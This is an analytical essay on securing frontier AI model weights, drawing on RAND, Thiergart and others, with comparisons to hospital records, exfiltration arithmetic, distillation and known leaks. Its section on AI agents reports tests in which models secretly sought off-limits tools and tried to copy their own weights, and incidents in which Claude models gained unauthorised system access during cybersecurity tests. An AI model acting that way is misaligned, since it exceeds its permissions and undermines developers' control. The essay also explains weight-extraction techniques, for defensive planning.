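The first is a set of reviewed functions. For ordinary inference, the function accepts text and returns the model's output. For fine-tuning, RAND suggests two functions. One takes inputs in numerical form and returns the results from the model's final layer. The other takes gradients for that layer, which indicate how the layer's results should change, and passes them back through the model. Trusted researchers can then fine-tune the model without holding the weights file.

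RAND warns that reviewers have to look for code that exposes weights indirectly, as well as code that copies them directly. Even a function that returns a single weight by its position can expose all of them, because a script can call it for every position. Letting researchers choose the loss function, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, is also risky. If the loss function can refer to the weights, for example, an engineer could define the "error" as the value of one weight and read it.

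An interface that returns a layer's internal values can also leak weights. Many layers multiply an input vector *x* by a weight matrix *W* to get an output *y* = *Wx*. If the interface reveals both *x* and *y*, and *x* has *n* entries, then *n* linearly independent inputs are enough to solve for *W*. If the inputs are the columns of *X* and the corresponding outputs are the columns of *Y*, then *W* = *YX*⁻¹. For a square matrix with *n* = 10,000, 10,000 queries reveal 100 million weights, apart from rounding errors. No single query looks like theft, so reviewers have to consider what someone could learn from many queries together.

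RAND's second design lets researchers run any code on a server that holds the weights, but limits how much data can leave the server. The third has them work in a room with an isolated computer, where they can inspect the weights freely but can't bring in or take out any electronic device. This design suits the most open-ended work, though RAND notes that it costs more and is hard to scale.

RAND also recommends limiting how many people have the more powerful kinds of access. At SL3, it would allow at most 100 people to run arbitrary code behind an output limit, 50 to have direct access on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies, or no more than 170 people in total. These numbers rest on expert judgement. Some experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical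 or unjustified. Better interfaces reduce the disagreement, because people who lose direct read access to the weights can still do most of the same work.

### Jobs that test the argument

RAND concedes that much existing software doesn't fit any of its three designs. Popular tools for debugging and interpretability research give users full access to the weights, so a developer that adopts RAND's approach has to rebuild tools as well as change permissions.

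*Inference engineering* is the easiest of these jobs to do without reading the weights. A model's speed depends mostly on the size and arrangement of its weights, because multiplying two matrices usually takes about the same time whatever numbers they contain. Engineers can therefore do much of the work of making a model faster using random numbers in the same arrangement. They need the real weights to check that a faster or compressed version still answers well, but a reviewed program can run that test and return only the scores.

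*Debugging* is harder because nobody can list in advance every question an engineer will ask. When training goes wrong, engineers often need only summaries that a reviewed function can supply, such as the largest value in each layer or the number of entries that are no longer valid numbers. When the fault is unfamiliar, an engineer may need information that no existing function provides, and then has to wait for a new function or go to the isolated room.

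Interpretability research is the strongest case for direct access. A researcher typically runs a few lines of code, looks at the result and decides what to try next. Thiergart and colleagues put interpretability work that needs the weights inside the weight enclave, but they forbid interactive coding there and require all code to pass testing and be cryptographically signed before it enters. At SL3, RAND's second design instead lets the researcher run unreviewed code as long as little data comes out. At SL5, RAND expects such research to move to a completely isolated network.

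A lab could reduce the delay by having researchers develop their methods interactively on models whose weights are already public, then submit the finished tools for use on the secret model. This wouldn't help with behaviour that appears only in the most capable model. To study that behaviour, the lab would have to either accept slower research or give a small group of people very broad access.

### Outside evaluators

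The same question applies to evaluators from other organisations, who start with less trust. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts for *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Google supported the work. The paper describes three levels of access. At AL1, evaluators send queries and see outputs. AL2 adds partial access to the model's internals, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words, and may include fine-tuning. AL3 gives full access to weights, architecture, training data and development documents.

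Hurel and colleagues also rate how far each kind of access contributes to different risks. "High" means that an attack would be much harder without that access. A dash means that they list no risk for the combination. These are some of their ratings:

| Access to the model | Theft | Manipulation | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts its term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
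| Query it | Medium | – | High | Low | Medium |
| Read its internals | High | – | Medium | High | – |
| Write to its internals | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |

They regard write access as the riskiest overall, because the holder can tamper directly with the model's behaviour. They rate its theft risk below that of read access, which supports keeping the two permissions separate. An evaluator can fine-tune a model through a service without ever receiving its weights.

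The row for reading internals is too broad to use as a permission. It covers both the complete weights and selected activations, which are the intermediate values a model computes as it runs. A few activations from a test prompt are of little use to a thief, but someone who obtains the complete weights has stolen the model. Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative, and a developer using them would benefit from splitting this row before assigning roles.

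Evaluators have good reasons to want more access than queries allow. Hurel and colleagues cite research showing that tests based only on inputs and outputs can point to the wrong cause of a model's behaviour. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also commit to giving independent evaluators sufficient access, including to internal components and versions without safeguards where appropriate. The code doesn't define "sufficient", so each developer decides for itself.

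Sending evaluators the weights is the riskiest way to meet that commitment. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues recommend that evaluators instead work in secure enclaves or environments that block exports, through connections limited to the agreed task, with credentials that expire automatically. These measures resemble RAND's designs for employees, so a developer with good internal interfaces has already built much of what it needs to give outsiders access.

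### Mythos Preview and the limits of a use permission

Withholding the weights doesn't prevent misuse if the wrong people can use the model. In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking capabilities, to a limited group through a programme called Project Glasswing. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that an unauthorised group reached the model on the day the programme launched, through access that Anthropic had given a third-party contractor. The essay does not report that the weights were stolen.

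In the formal model, the contractor's entry in *UA* and the permission attached to its role were both legitimate. The rule compares a session with two lists, but doesn't identify the person using the session. A developer that grants access to a contractor also relies on the contractor to control its own staff, accounts and passwords. Hurel and colleagues recommend multifactor authentication and hardware security keys, which make credentials harder to share or steal. They also recommend assessing the outside organisation's security before giving it access, and finding and closing dormant accounts.

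Unauthorised use of a model is less serious than theft of its weights because the developer can end it. People who can only query the model lose access when the developer closes their accounts, although they keep the answers they have already obtained. Someone who steals the weights can run the model indefinitely and retrain it to remove its safeguards. Still, a few hours with a model that finds software vulnerabilities could be enough to do real damage, so developers shouldn't assume that permission to use a model is harmless and give it to everyone by default.

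A later dispute over the same family of models showed that a developer can withdraw use from some users and not others. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, reported in June that a US export order had shut down other versions of Mythos. Some early testers, including the security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco, kept their preview access, while ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost its own. If ENISA had held a copy of the weights, cutting off its account would not have stopped it from running the model.

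### Programs and administrators

A table that gives most employees no permission to read the raw weights can be misleading, because programs read the weights on their behalf. An inference program runs under a service identity, an account used by a program, which needs permission to read them. An engineer who can edit the program can make it send the weights somewhere else. In practice, people have their own permissions plus those of every program they can alter.

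RAND defines "sensitive interactions" broadly. From SL2 up, the term covers direct access to the weights, any code that can access them, and any code or configuration that affects the system's security. Someone who maintains the inference program therefore faces the same restrictions as someone who opens the weight file. At SL3, RAND also rules out access by third-party services and indefinite access, so permissions lapse unless renewed.

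A more basic difficulty is that someone has to be able to edit *UA* and *PA*. An administrator with no permission to read the weights can grant themselves that permission, read the file and then remove the entry. Hospitals have the same problem with the people who run their records databases.

A developer can limit administrators by enforcing access to the weights in hardware. Thiergart and colleagues want AI accelerators, the chips that run the model, to control their own memory, so that even someone with full administrative rights on the host computer couldn't use it to read the protected parts. RAND's version at SL4 uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area inside a processor, to generate the key that encrypts the weights. The key never leaves that area, so an administrator who copies the weight file gets only encrypted data.

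Current chips don't fully deliver this. According to Thiergart and colleagues, memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators depends on a protected environment in the host's main processor, so the accelerator doesn't control it alone. The threat models for commercial designs also exclude physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues urge developers to engage with chip makers early, because hardware security features take years to develop.

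Someone also has to decide what the role table should contain. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) uses published safety frameworks, risk reports and laws to reconstruct how a typical frontier developer governs its internal use of AI. The documents described access controls in some detail but named nobody responsible for access policy. Carlucci and colleagues point out that such owners may exist without appearing in public documents. If they don't, the rules can loosen over time even while the system enforces them perfectly, because reviewers who approve one reasonable exception at a time may never notice how much access the exceptions add up to.

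### AI agents as holders of access

Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues defined a user as a human being for simplicity, but noted that the definition could be extended to machines and autonomous agents. Developers now have to extend it in this way. Carlucci and colleagues consider the risk of losing control especially acute when AI systems can write to a developer's code and infrastructure, and perhaps to the pipelines that train and evaluate those systems.

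*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) found that most US government policies on insider risk define an insider as a person or as personnel. Yet AI models now work on classified military networks with authorised access to sensitive data. In tests, models have secretly tried to reach tools that were off limits, and have tried to copy their own weights. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that these artificial tests don't show that models will act the same way in ordinary use. They recommend adversarial testing for each use, continuous monitoring and clear procedures for revoking an agent's access.

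The simplest way to deploy an agent is to let it use an employee's account, but this gives it every permission the employee has. An agent asked to fix a bug in a website does not need to be able to start training jobs, even if its user can. Existing roles and sessions can solve this by giving the agent its own identity and a session with only the roles its task requires, which will often be fewer than its user holds. Thiergart and colleagues apply a similar idea to research, where AI models write and run experiments on confined machines with limited privileges, outside the weight enclaves.

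A restriction works only if the surrounding system enforces it. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models reached the internet because a third party's evaluation environment was misconfigured. Anthropic attributed the incidents partly to a failure of its operational security and partly to the models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Either better-behaved models or a correctly configured network would have reduced the harm, but a developer can test a network more conclusively than a model's intentions.

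### Requiring two people

Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended separation of privilege. A lock that needs two keys is safer than one with a single key, because no single accident, deception or breach of trust can open it. Dual authorisation applies this principle to individual actions. In the formal model, it adds a condition to the access rule, so that the system performs a sensitive operation only if two different users, each with a role that may approve it, have agreed.

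At SL3, RAND requires at least two people to approve updates to sensitive code, and stresses that there must be no way round this, such as a "force submit" button or direct access to the underlying files. Several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, must approve each full copy of the weights, for example when setting up a new data centre. Thiergart and colleagues require at least one approver of operations on weights to be a custodian with the highest clearance in their scheme. They suggest enforcing the rule by splitting a cryptographic secret so that neither person can reconstruct it alone.

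The rule depends on two accounts representing two independent judgements. An attacker who has taken over two employees' computers can propose a change from one and approve it from the other. At SL4, RAND addresses this with a delay of at least 24 hours before a change to the weight interface takes effect, so that more people can see and block it. NIST suggests rotating approval duties to make it harder for colleagues to collude. An AI agent shouldn't count as the second person if the first person controls it, or if the same model wrote the change.

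Approvers who face hundreds of requests a day soon stop reading them, so a developer should require dual authorisation only for rare and serious actions, such as copying weights, deploying a new version or changing the code that protects the weights, and not for ordinary queries. Labs can do this more easily than hospitals, where staff open records constantly and a second approval for each one would bring care to a halt.

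### Running only approved code

If programs do nearly all the reading, a developer has to control which programs can run alongside the weights. Most computers run any program that nobody has blocked. Thiergart and colleagues reverse this inside weight enclaves, where the system runs only programs on an approved list.

Signatures make the list enforceable. After reviewers have tested a program, a signing system computes a short fingerprint of its code and signs the fingerprint with a secret key. Before running the program, the accelerator recomputes the fingerprint and checks it against the signature. If anyone has altered the code since the review, the check fails and the accelerator won't run the program. Thiergart and colleagues extend the check beyond the chip's built-in software to the small programs that carry out each step of a model's calculations.

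A signature proves that someone approved the code, but the code may still be unsafe. Several approved programs may also be dangerous in combination. For example, one might move a block of weights into temporary memory, and another might export the contents of that memory. Thiergart and colleagues call these composition attacks and say that current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent them. They consider two remedies promising. The chip could accept operations only in an approved order, or developers could combine many small steps into larger programs and verify that these leak nothing, individually or together.

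RAND's strictest design, for security level 5 (SL5), stores weights in sealed devices that can run and fine-tune a model but have no function for exporting its weights. These limits are built into the hardware. RAND knows of no existing device of this kind, and it isn't clear that one could handle a frontier model's initial training.

Simpler versions are already in use. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes "binary allowlisting", which permits only approved programs to run. RAND places that measure at SL4, although the essay puts frontier companies' overall security closer to SL3.

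### Emergency override

Hospitals allow a large exception to their access rules for emergencies. A doctor may need the record of an unconscious patient on another ward, and the patient could die if the system denies access. HIPAA therefore requires a procedure for obtaining electronic health information in an emergency. Many records systems let staff override a denial by giving a reason, which the system logs for later review. Security specialists call this "breaking the glass".

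Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg studied how staff used such an override mechanism in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs* (2006). They found that staff used it too often, and across too much of the hospital, for it to count as an exception. The log was also too large for anyone to review the overrides with reasonable effort. Frequent overrides suggest that the roles described the hospital's work badly, not necessarily that doctors and nurses were doing anything wrong. The researchers used the log to look for ways to reduce the need for overrides.

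An AI developer has much less reason than a hospital to allow an override that lets someone read the raw data. A doctor who can't open a record may lack the information needed to save a patient, but an engineer can bring a model back online without seeing its weights, by restarting the approved inference program or loading another protected copy. Even a hospital that depended on the model would need a backup service rather than an engineer with access to the weights. A mistaken override would also do more harm at an AI developer, because a review the next day can't recover a stolen model.

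At SL5, RAND goes further and allows no backup access to the encryption keys, so a company that loses a key also loses the data that key protects. Staff may not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault in a live service. These rules are harsh for a business with paying customers, and a developer would need several protected copies of its data, with separate keys, before adopting them.

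Labs need to act quickly when a model is causing harm or an intruder is inside the network. NIST advises organisations to consider the risks of dual authorisation when public safety demands an immediate response. The urgent step in such cases is usually to remove access by suspending an account, stopping an agent or taking a model offline. A developer can let one person on duty do any of these alone and still require two people to restore access. Carlucci and colleagues found the reverse in the public documents they studied, which named someone who could temporarily widen a model's deployment before an audit, but nobody with the same authority to narrow it.

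## Copying: how weights differ from records once someone can read them

Roles, approvals and signed code control what happens inside an organisation's own systems. They have no effect on a copy that has already left. The main argument against relying on record-keeping controls for model weights starts from this fact and has three premises:

- A permission check does nothing after a permitted read.
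- One complete copy of the weights gives its holder the model's whole capability for good.
- Losses of records are partial, and the organisation that held them can repair the damage.

If these premises are true, controls that are enough for records would not be enough for weights, because a hospital can tolerate an occasional improper read but an AI developer can't tolerate any.

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, treats access to the weights as equivalent to having trained the model, which supports the premise about capability.

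The premise about permission checks is true of both weights and records. A clerk who has read a diagnosis can repeat it to anyone, and the records system can't prevent this. The other two premises need more qualification.

### Records lost in bulk

A clerk who looks up a neighbour usually takes only some of the records, but a large breach can expose millions of people. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the federal workforce, announced that intruders had stolen background-investigation records on 21.5 million people. Many of them had filled in the government's security clearance form, which asks about debts, drug use and foreign contacts. The intruders also took 5.6 million people's fingerprints. The government paid for identity-theft monitoring, but it couldn't recall the stolen files or change anyone's fingerprints.

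How well an organisation can repair a loss depends on the kind of record. A bank can cancel a stolen card number within minutes, which makes the thief's copy nearly worthless, but a hospital can't cancel a diagnosis. Weights are like the diagnosis because the developer can withdraw a model from its own service but can't stop a stolen copy from running.

The OPM breach therefore counts against the argument as usually stated, because some records are as hard to recall as weights, and ordinary controls weren't enough for them either. The difference between opening one item and copying a whole collection is more important. A hospital can let its clerks open thousands of individual files while forbidding anyone to export the database. A developer can't separate reading from exporting in this way for a checkpoint, since anyone who can read the entire file can export it. Permission to read the raw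 weights is closer to permission to copy the OPM database than to permission to open one employee's file.

### What a stolen model is worth

Stolen weights can't be used without computing power. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a state such as Russia couldn't make money by selling public access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and economies of scale to match OpenAI's prices. Banerjee allows a possible exception for a model that wasn't previously available to the public and performs exceptionally well for its price.

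This objection applies mainly to thieves who want to run a business. Someone who wants a model for private use needs far less hardware. Two terabytes of weights fit in the memory of about a dozen data-centre accelerators with 190 gigabytes each. That is too few to serve millions of customers, but enough for a small group to look for software vulnerabilities or get help with a weapon. A large state would have the hardware to do more, including retraining the model.

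Stolen weights also lose value with age. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best models whose weights anyone can download. A thief keeps the file permanently, but the advantage over people using downloadable models may last only months. The thief could still do great harm in that time if the model were unusually good at hacking, because victims would have had little time to prepare. Bengio and colleagues also point out that a thief would not face the legal and commercial pressures that restrain a legitimate developer.

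A more technical objection is that part of a model may be worth very little. Half of a model's weights might not produce a working model, whereas half of a patient database still exposes half of the patients. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a partial copy is far less valuable than a complete one. But many large models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only some parts of the model work on any given input, and RAND warns that a thief might get dangerous capabilities from as little as a quarter of such a model. RAND sees no clear sign that 1 percent would be useful, but notes that research on the question is at an early stage.

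These objections weaken the copying argument, but it is still important. Weights can be dangerous only for a limited time and only if someone has suitable hardware to run them, but within those limits a single copy is enough to cause harm. Defenders also have an option with weights that they don't have with records. Because a small fragment of the weights has little value, defenders who can't prevent every leak can try to make a complete copy take too long.

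### How long a transfer takes

The time needed to move a file is *t* = 8*S*/*r*, where *S* is its size in bytes, *r* is the speed of the connection in bits per second, and 8 is the number of bits in a byte. The table applies this to 10-kilobyte records and a 2-terabyte model. The slowest speed, 400 kilobytes an hour, is an example RAND gives of a limit on a server holding weights.

| Data | Size | At 10 Gbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s | At 400 kB an hour |
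|---|---|---|---|---|
| One record | 10 kB | 8 microseconds | 0.08 seconds | 90 seconds |
| A million records | 10 GB | 8 seconds | 22 hours | 2.9 years |
| Weights, allowing for a tenfold smaller effective size | 200 GB | 2 minutes 40 seconds | 19 days | 57 years |
| Weights, full size | 2 TB | 27 minutes | 185 days | 571 years |

At 10 Gbit/s, an ordinary speed inside a data centre, the weights can be copied in about half an hour, so their size gives them little protection. At 1 Mbit/s, slower than most home broadband, copying the million records takes less than a day, while copying the weights takes about six months. That delay protects the weights only if someone notices the transfer before it finishes.

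The weights in this example always take 200 times as long to copy as the million records, because the file is 200 times as large. A slower connection helps defenders by making the weights take too long to copy for a theft to be useful or likely to succeed. It can't protect a single record this way, because the record takes only a minute and a half to copy even at the slowest speed in the table.

Limiting transfer speed can still help protect records. If each of the 21.5 million OPM records had occupied 10 kilobytes, the set would have totaled 215 gigabytes and taken about 20 days to copy out at 1 Mbit/s. Stopping the transfer halfway would have protected about half of the people in it. With model weights, the same interruption might prevent all of the harm, if half a model were useless.

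Compression shortens these times, in some cases from months to days according to Brown and colleagues, so any limit must allow for it. RAND recommends assuming that the effective size of the weights is at most a tenth of the file's size in memory, and preferably less. This margin also allows for the possibility that a partial copy is useful and for undiscovered improvements in theft methods.

### Weight enclaves and outbound limits

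Thiergart and colleagues propose weight enclaves, which are isolated parts of the network where training, inference, fine-tuning and research that needs direct access to the weights all take place. Code and data can enter after checks, and results can leave over a connection with a fixed maximum speed. Each enclave occupies a single building or site, and no network directly connects two enclaves.

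Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the connection's maximum speed. An intruder who gains enough control can change a limit set in software, but a physically slow connection stays slow whatever the software does. The enclave also needs monitoring, and the hardware limit still protects it when monitoring fails. RAND lists output limits as an option at SL3 and requires hardware to enforce them from SL4.

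A developer setting a limit must decide how much of the model may leave over a given period. RAND suggests less than 1 percent of the weights per year, counting everything that leaves the server, which is 20 gigabytes for a 2-terabyte file. The 400-kilobyte hourly limit would release at most 3.5 gigabytes a year, well below 1 percent of the full file. But after the tenfold reduction in the file's effective size, 3.5 gigabytes is 1.75 percent of it, so a cautious developer would choose a slower rate.

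RAND's other example allows too much data to be removed by RAND's own standard. It gives each approved researcher a quota of 1 gigabyte a month and caps the number of accounts at, for example, 50. One account could then remove 12 gigabytes a year, and all 50 together could remove 600, which is 30 percent of a 2-terabyte file and three times the file's effective size. An attacker would have to control many accounts, or recruit many researchers, to use the whole allowance. Still, a developer that wants a firm guarantee has to limit the total, because with only per-person quotas the total grows with the number of researchers.

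The design assumes, as Thiergart and colleagues state openly, that the weights are much larger than the outputs people legitimately need. If a required output is as large as the weights, a connection fast enough for the output is also fast enough for the weights, and the developer needs a different control. RAND adds that the approach may stop working if much smaller models gain dangerous capabilities, because a small file can be copied out quickly even over a slow connection.

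A popular public service could already violate the assumption. If it produces 100 billion tokens a day at about four bytes each, its legitimate output is 400 gigabytes a day, and an intruder sending out that much data could copy 2 terabytes of weights in five days. A limit on each server would slow copying more. A server producing 10,000 tokens a second sends out only 40 kilobytes a second, so a complete copy through that one server would take 579 days. But the service needs about 116 such servers, and an intruder who controlled all of them could divide the copying among them. Services that produce images or video send out far more data than text services, so they need even looser limits.

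Thiergart and colleagues avoid this problem by designing their network for internal use only. They expect the most valuable frontier models to spend more time doing research for the developer than answering customers. This design suits a developer that keeps its best model secret. A company that sells access to the same model has to accept a weaker limit or keep the public version's weights in a separate system.

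### What an outbound limit costs

Researchers working under a tight limit have to consider the size of every result. Thiergart and colleagues suggest processing outputs inside the enclave, for example by removing a model's intermediate reasoning, combining results, or sending out only the information someone needs. A capable model inside the enclave could also write an experiment plan for a less capable model outside to carry out, so that only a few pages leave the enclave even if the experiment produces gigabytes of data. These measures take effort, and a researcher who later finds that a discarded detail mattered has to run the work again.

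A bandwidth limit hinders training much more when the training spans several sites. In one common method, each site holds a copy of the model and works on its own share of the data. The sites then exchange gradients, numbers that indicate how each weight should change. A model with a trillion weights has a trillion gradients, which occupy 2 terabytes at two bytes each. The legitimate traffic in one exchange is therefore as large as the weight file that the limit is supposed to keep inside, and would take 185 days to send at 1 Mbit/s.

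Thiergart and colleagues would send anything too large for the connection on encrypted physical storage, such as a drive carried by a courier. A courier who delivers 2 terabytes once a day moves data at an average of 185 Mbit/s. That is fast enough for a method that exchanges gradients daily, which they mention as a speculative possibility for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), but a courier could not support a method that exchanges them every few seconds. Using a courier also creates a new way to steal the data, so the drives need guarding and the encryption keys have to travel separately.

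Fast encrypted links between sites would be more convenient, but Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether they can withstand attacks by a capable state, even with several encryption devices in a row. They acknowledge that their rules might make training across distant sites infeasible. A developer that planned to spread one training run over several data centres could lose far more from this limit than from slower research, and would have to consider it before deciding where to build.

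A hospital doesn't face the same conflict, because it rarely needs to send its entire patient database anywhere. When it does, for a backup or a change of supplier, it can require special approval for the transfer. A developer that trains across sites may need to make transfers of that size all day.

### Encryption during computation

An outbound limit slows down a copy leaving the enclave, while encryption is meant to make the copy useless. Organisations routinely encrypt files in storage and in transit, and both methods work for weights. But ordinary processors can't multiply encrypted numbers, so the server has to decrypt the weights before a program can use them. Anyone who can read its memory can then copy them.

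Confidential computing reduces this exposure by decrypting the weights only inside a protected area of the hardware, such as the trusted execution environments that RAND recommends for SL4. For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues want a version that keeps data encrypted on the way into and out of each accelerator, and between accelerators.

*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that Nvidia's confidential computing controls which software may read an accelerator's main memory but doesn't encrypt the contents. Encryption would slow the accelerator too much, because it rereads the weights at every step. Someone with physical access to the hardware might therefore recover the weights despite the software controls. This matters most for developers that rent accelerators from cloud companies, because other people own and maintain the machines.

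Confidential computing also has to cover every component that handles the weights, because one unsupported machine in a group can break the protection. According to Jain and colleagues, confidential computing adds about 10 to 20 percent to response times, and most inference runs without it. A developer may hesitate to accept that delay in a service whose customers notice pauses.

Weights are more exposed to this weakness than most records. A records system can load a patient's file when a doctor asks for it and clear it from memory afterwards. An inference server loads the weights when it starts and keeps them in memory for as long as it runs, often through millions of requests. The weights also don't change, so an intruder who copies part of the file can come back later for the rest.

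Jain and colleagues propose scattering the weights around an accelerator's memory so that a stolen copy of the raw memory is hard to reassemble. They say the aim is to make theft more difficult, and they don't claim to keep the weights secret from someone who controls the server's software, so their method is a supplement to encryption. Thiergart and colleagues would instead require hardware that detects tampering and can erase sensitive data in response.

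In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research to rank possible projects. Confidential computing came fourth for importance and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights came eighth, but neither was in the top six for cost-effectiveness. This is informed opinion from a small group, and it agrees with the technical evidence that such protection would be valuable but difficult to provide.

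Even perfect encryption would leave one opening. The protected area has to release the model's outputs, or nobody could use it.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student's developer sends the teacher many questions, keeps the answers and adjusts the student to produce similar ones. It is a standard technique that developers often use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. A competitor can also use it without permission to copy some of a model's capability, and doesn't need to read the weights to do so.

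A distilled model approximates the original and has some of its abilities, while a stolen copy behaves exactly like it. The competitor also needs the computing power and skill to train the student. Brown and colleagues note that distilled models typically perform significantly worse than their teachers. They also cite research that recovered a model's exact final layer through queries alone, so permitted use can occasionally leak real weights, though the final layer is a small part of a model.

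In a joint cybersecurity advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models without authorisation. They said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly hid their activity by spreading requests across many accounts, cloud providers and intermediaries. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and said it had substantially reduced the time and money they needed.

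Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (April 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had already accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling their models on a wide scale.

Some of the advisory's details are doubtful. The NSA, CISA and FBI list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek updated its models later, so the agencies may have combined several campaigns or used the names loosely. The error doesn't disprove the general accusation, but it makes the advisory weak evidence of how much distillation contributed to any particular model.

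An outbound limit designed to stop theft of the weights would do little against distillation. Ten billion tokens at four bytes each come to 40 gigabytes, or 2 percent of a 2-terabyte model, and they can leave through the same channel as every other customer's answers. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, they would cost only $150,000. The permissions in a role table don't help much either, because the competitor needs only permission to use the model.

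Data governance has long dealt with a similar problem. A hospital might let researchers ask for totals but not for individual records. A researcher asks how many patients on a ward have HIV, then how many have it if the patient in bed 12 is left out. If the totals are five and four, the researcher has learned that patient's diagnosis from two permitted answers. Statisticians respond by refusing questions about very small groups, limiting the number of questions, and adding small random errors to the answers. In *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy* (2003), Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that if these errors are too small, someone who asks enough questions can reconstruct almost the entire database.

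In both cases, each request looks acceptable and the harm comes from the total, so the defender has to track what each person has learned over time. For models at SL3, RAND recommends monitoring that combines a user's separate sessions and looks for unusual patterns across all users. The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend that companies share what they find, since a competitor can spread its questions over several providers. They suggest watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage and for subscriptions with unusually heavy use.

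The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, which resembles adding errors to a database's totals. A small error in a hospital's statistics rarely harms an honest researcher, but a customer wrongly suspected of distillation might unknowingly rely on answers that were deliberately made worse. A developer should therefore reserve this measure for accounts with strong evidence against them, and suspending those accounts may be better.

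When a developer lets the public use a model but keeps its weights secret, competitors can still gradually copy some of the model's abilities through distillation, which means training their own models on its outputs. The developer can prevent this only by restricting who uses the model, which reduces its income.

### Leaks and thefts on record

The clearest example of weights leaking after a permitted read is Meta's LLaMA, which the company gave to approved researchers in February 2023. The largest version had 65 billion weights, or about 130 gigabytes at two bytes each. About a week after Meta began taking requests, someone posted a public download link on the forum 4chan, and copies spread quickly. Meta's approval process couldn't control what recipients did with the weights.

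The leak of Meta's model also shows how quickly secrecy can lose its value. The company could not undo the leak, but the leaked model was the best one available from Meta for less than five months, because in July 2023 Meta released a successor, Llama 2, for the public to download.

In a second leak, in January 2024, a model of unknown origin appeared online and performed unusually well. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that an employee of one of the company's early customers had leaked a compressed copy of an older Mistral model. He said the copy carried a watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that identifies where they came from. Brown and colleagues tested such watermarks and found that they required few resources and were reasonably robust. A watermark can help a developer trace a leak, and may deter a customer who expects to be caught, but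 it doesn't stop anyone from running the copy.

RAND treats at least one of these incidents, and arguably both, as the irreversible leak of a leading model. Yet Bengio and colleagues report no confirmed, publicly documented instances of model weight theft as of December 2025. Both statements can be true if theft means breaking in or taking weights without authority to hold them. Meta and Mistral had given the weights to outsiders, and someone with legitimate access then passed them on. The distinction matters little for the copying argument, since the leaked file works equally well either way, but it matters more for choosing defences. Keeping the weights on the developer's own servers and letting outsiders use the model only through an interface would have prevented both leaks, but stronger protection against hackers would not have.

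No confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights appears to have become public in 2026 either. The year's known incidents involved other assets. In March Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool Claude Code. Fortune (2026) reported that the leak didn't expose Anthropic's model weights and that the company blamed human error in packaging a release. The unauthorised group that reached Mythos Preview in April was able to use the model but was not reported to have obtained its weights.

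In earlier cases, too, thieves and intruders took whatever they could reach. Axios reports that the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Bengio and colleagues mention an intrusion into Microsoft's email systems. These incidents show that AI companies attract capable intruders and disloyal insiders, but they reveal little about how often such people try to take weights.

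The absence of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that the weights are safe. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and a thief who uses the model privately gives the owner no reason to look for a copy. A company that does discover a theft may also prefer not to disclose it.

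## Audit logs: deterrence, detection and the time available to respond

An audit log records who did what to which data and when. Without one, a developer can't tell whether there was no theft or one that nobody noticed. The US Department of Health and Human Services' *January 2017 Cyber Newsletter* (2017) describes audit trails, which combine logs from applications, users and systems to follow activity across them. Because a log doesn't block anything by itself, it helps only when a person or a program acts on an entry. For model weights, most of its value depends on how soon they act.

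### What an entry contains

*Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) describes the access log of CareWeb, a records system at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Each entry had four fields: the time, the user, the patient and a code for the action. NIST's control AU-3 calls for six kinds of information. The entries below are invented examples.

| NIST field | Hospital entry | Entry for weights |
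|---|---|---|
| Type of event | Viewed laboratory results | Copied a checkpoint |
| Time | 28 April, 14:29:08 | 28 April, 14:29:08 |
| Place | Records server | Storage server in the weight enclave |
| Source | Workstation on ward 6 | Job 4471, running version 12 of the copying program |
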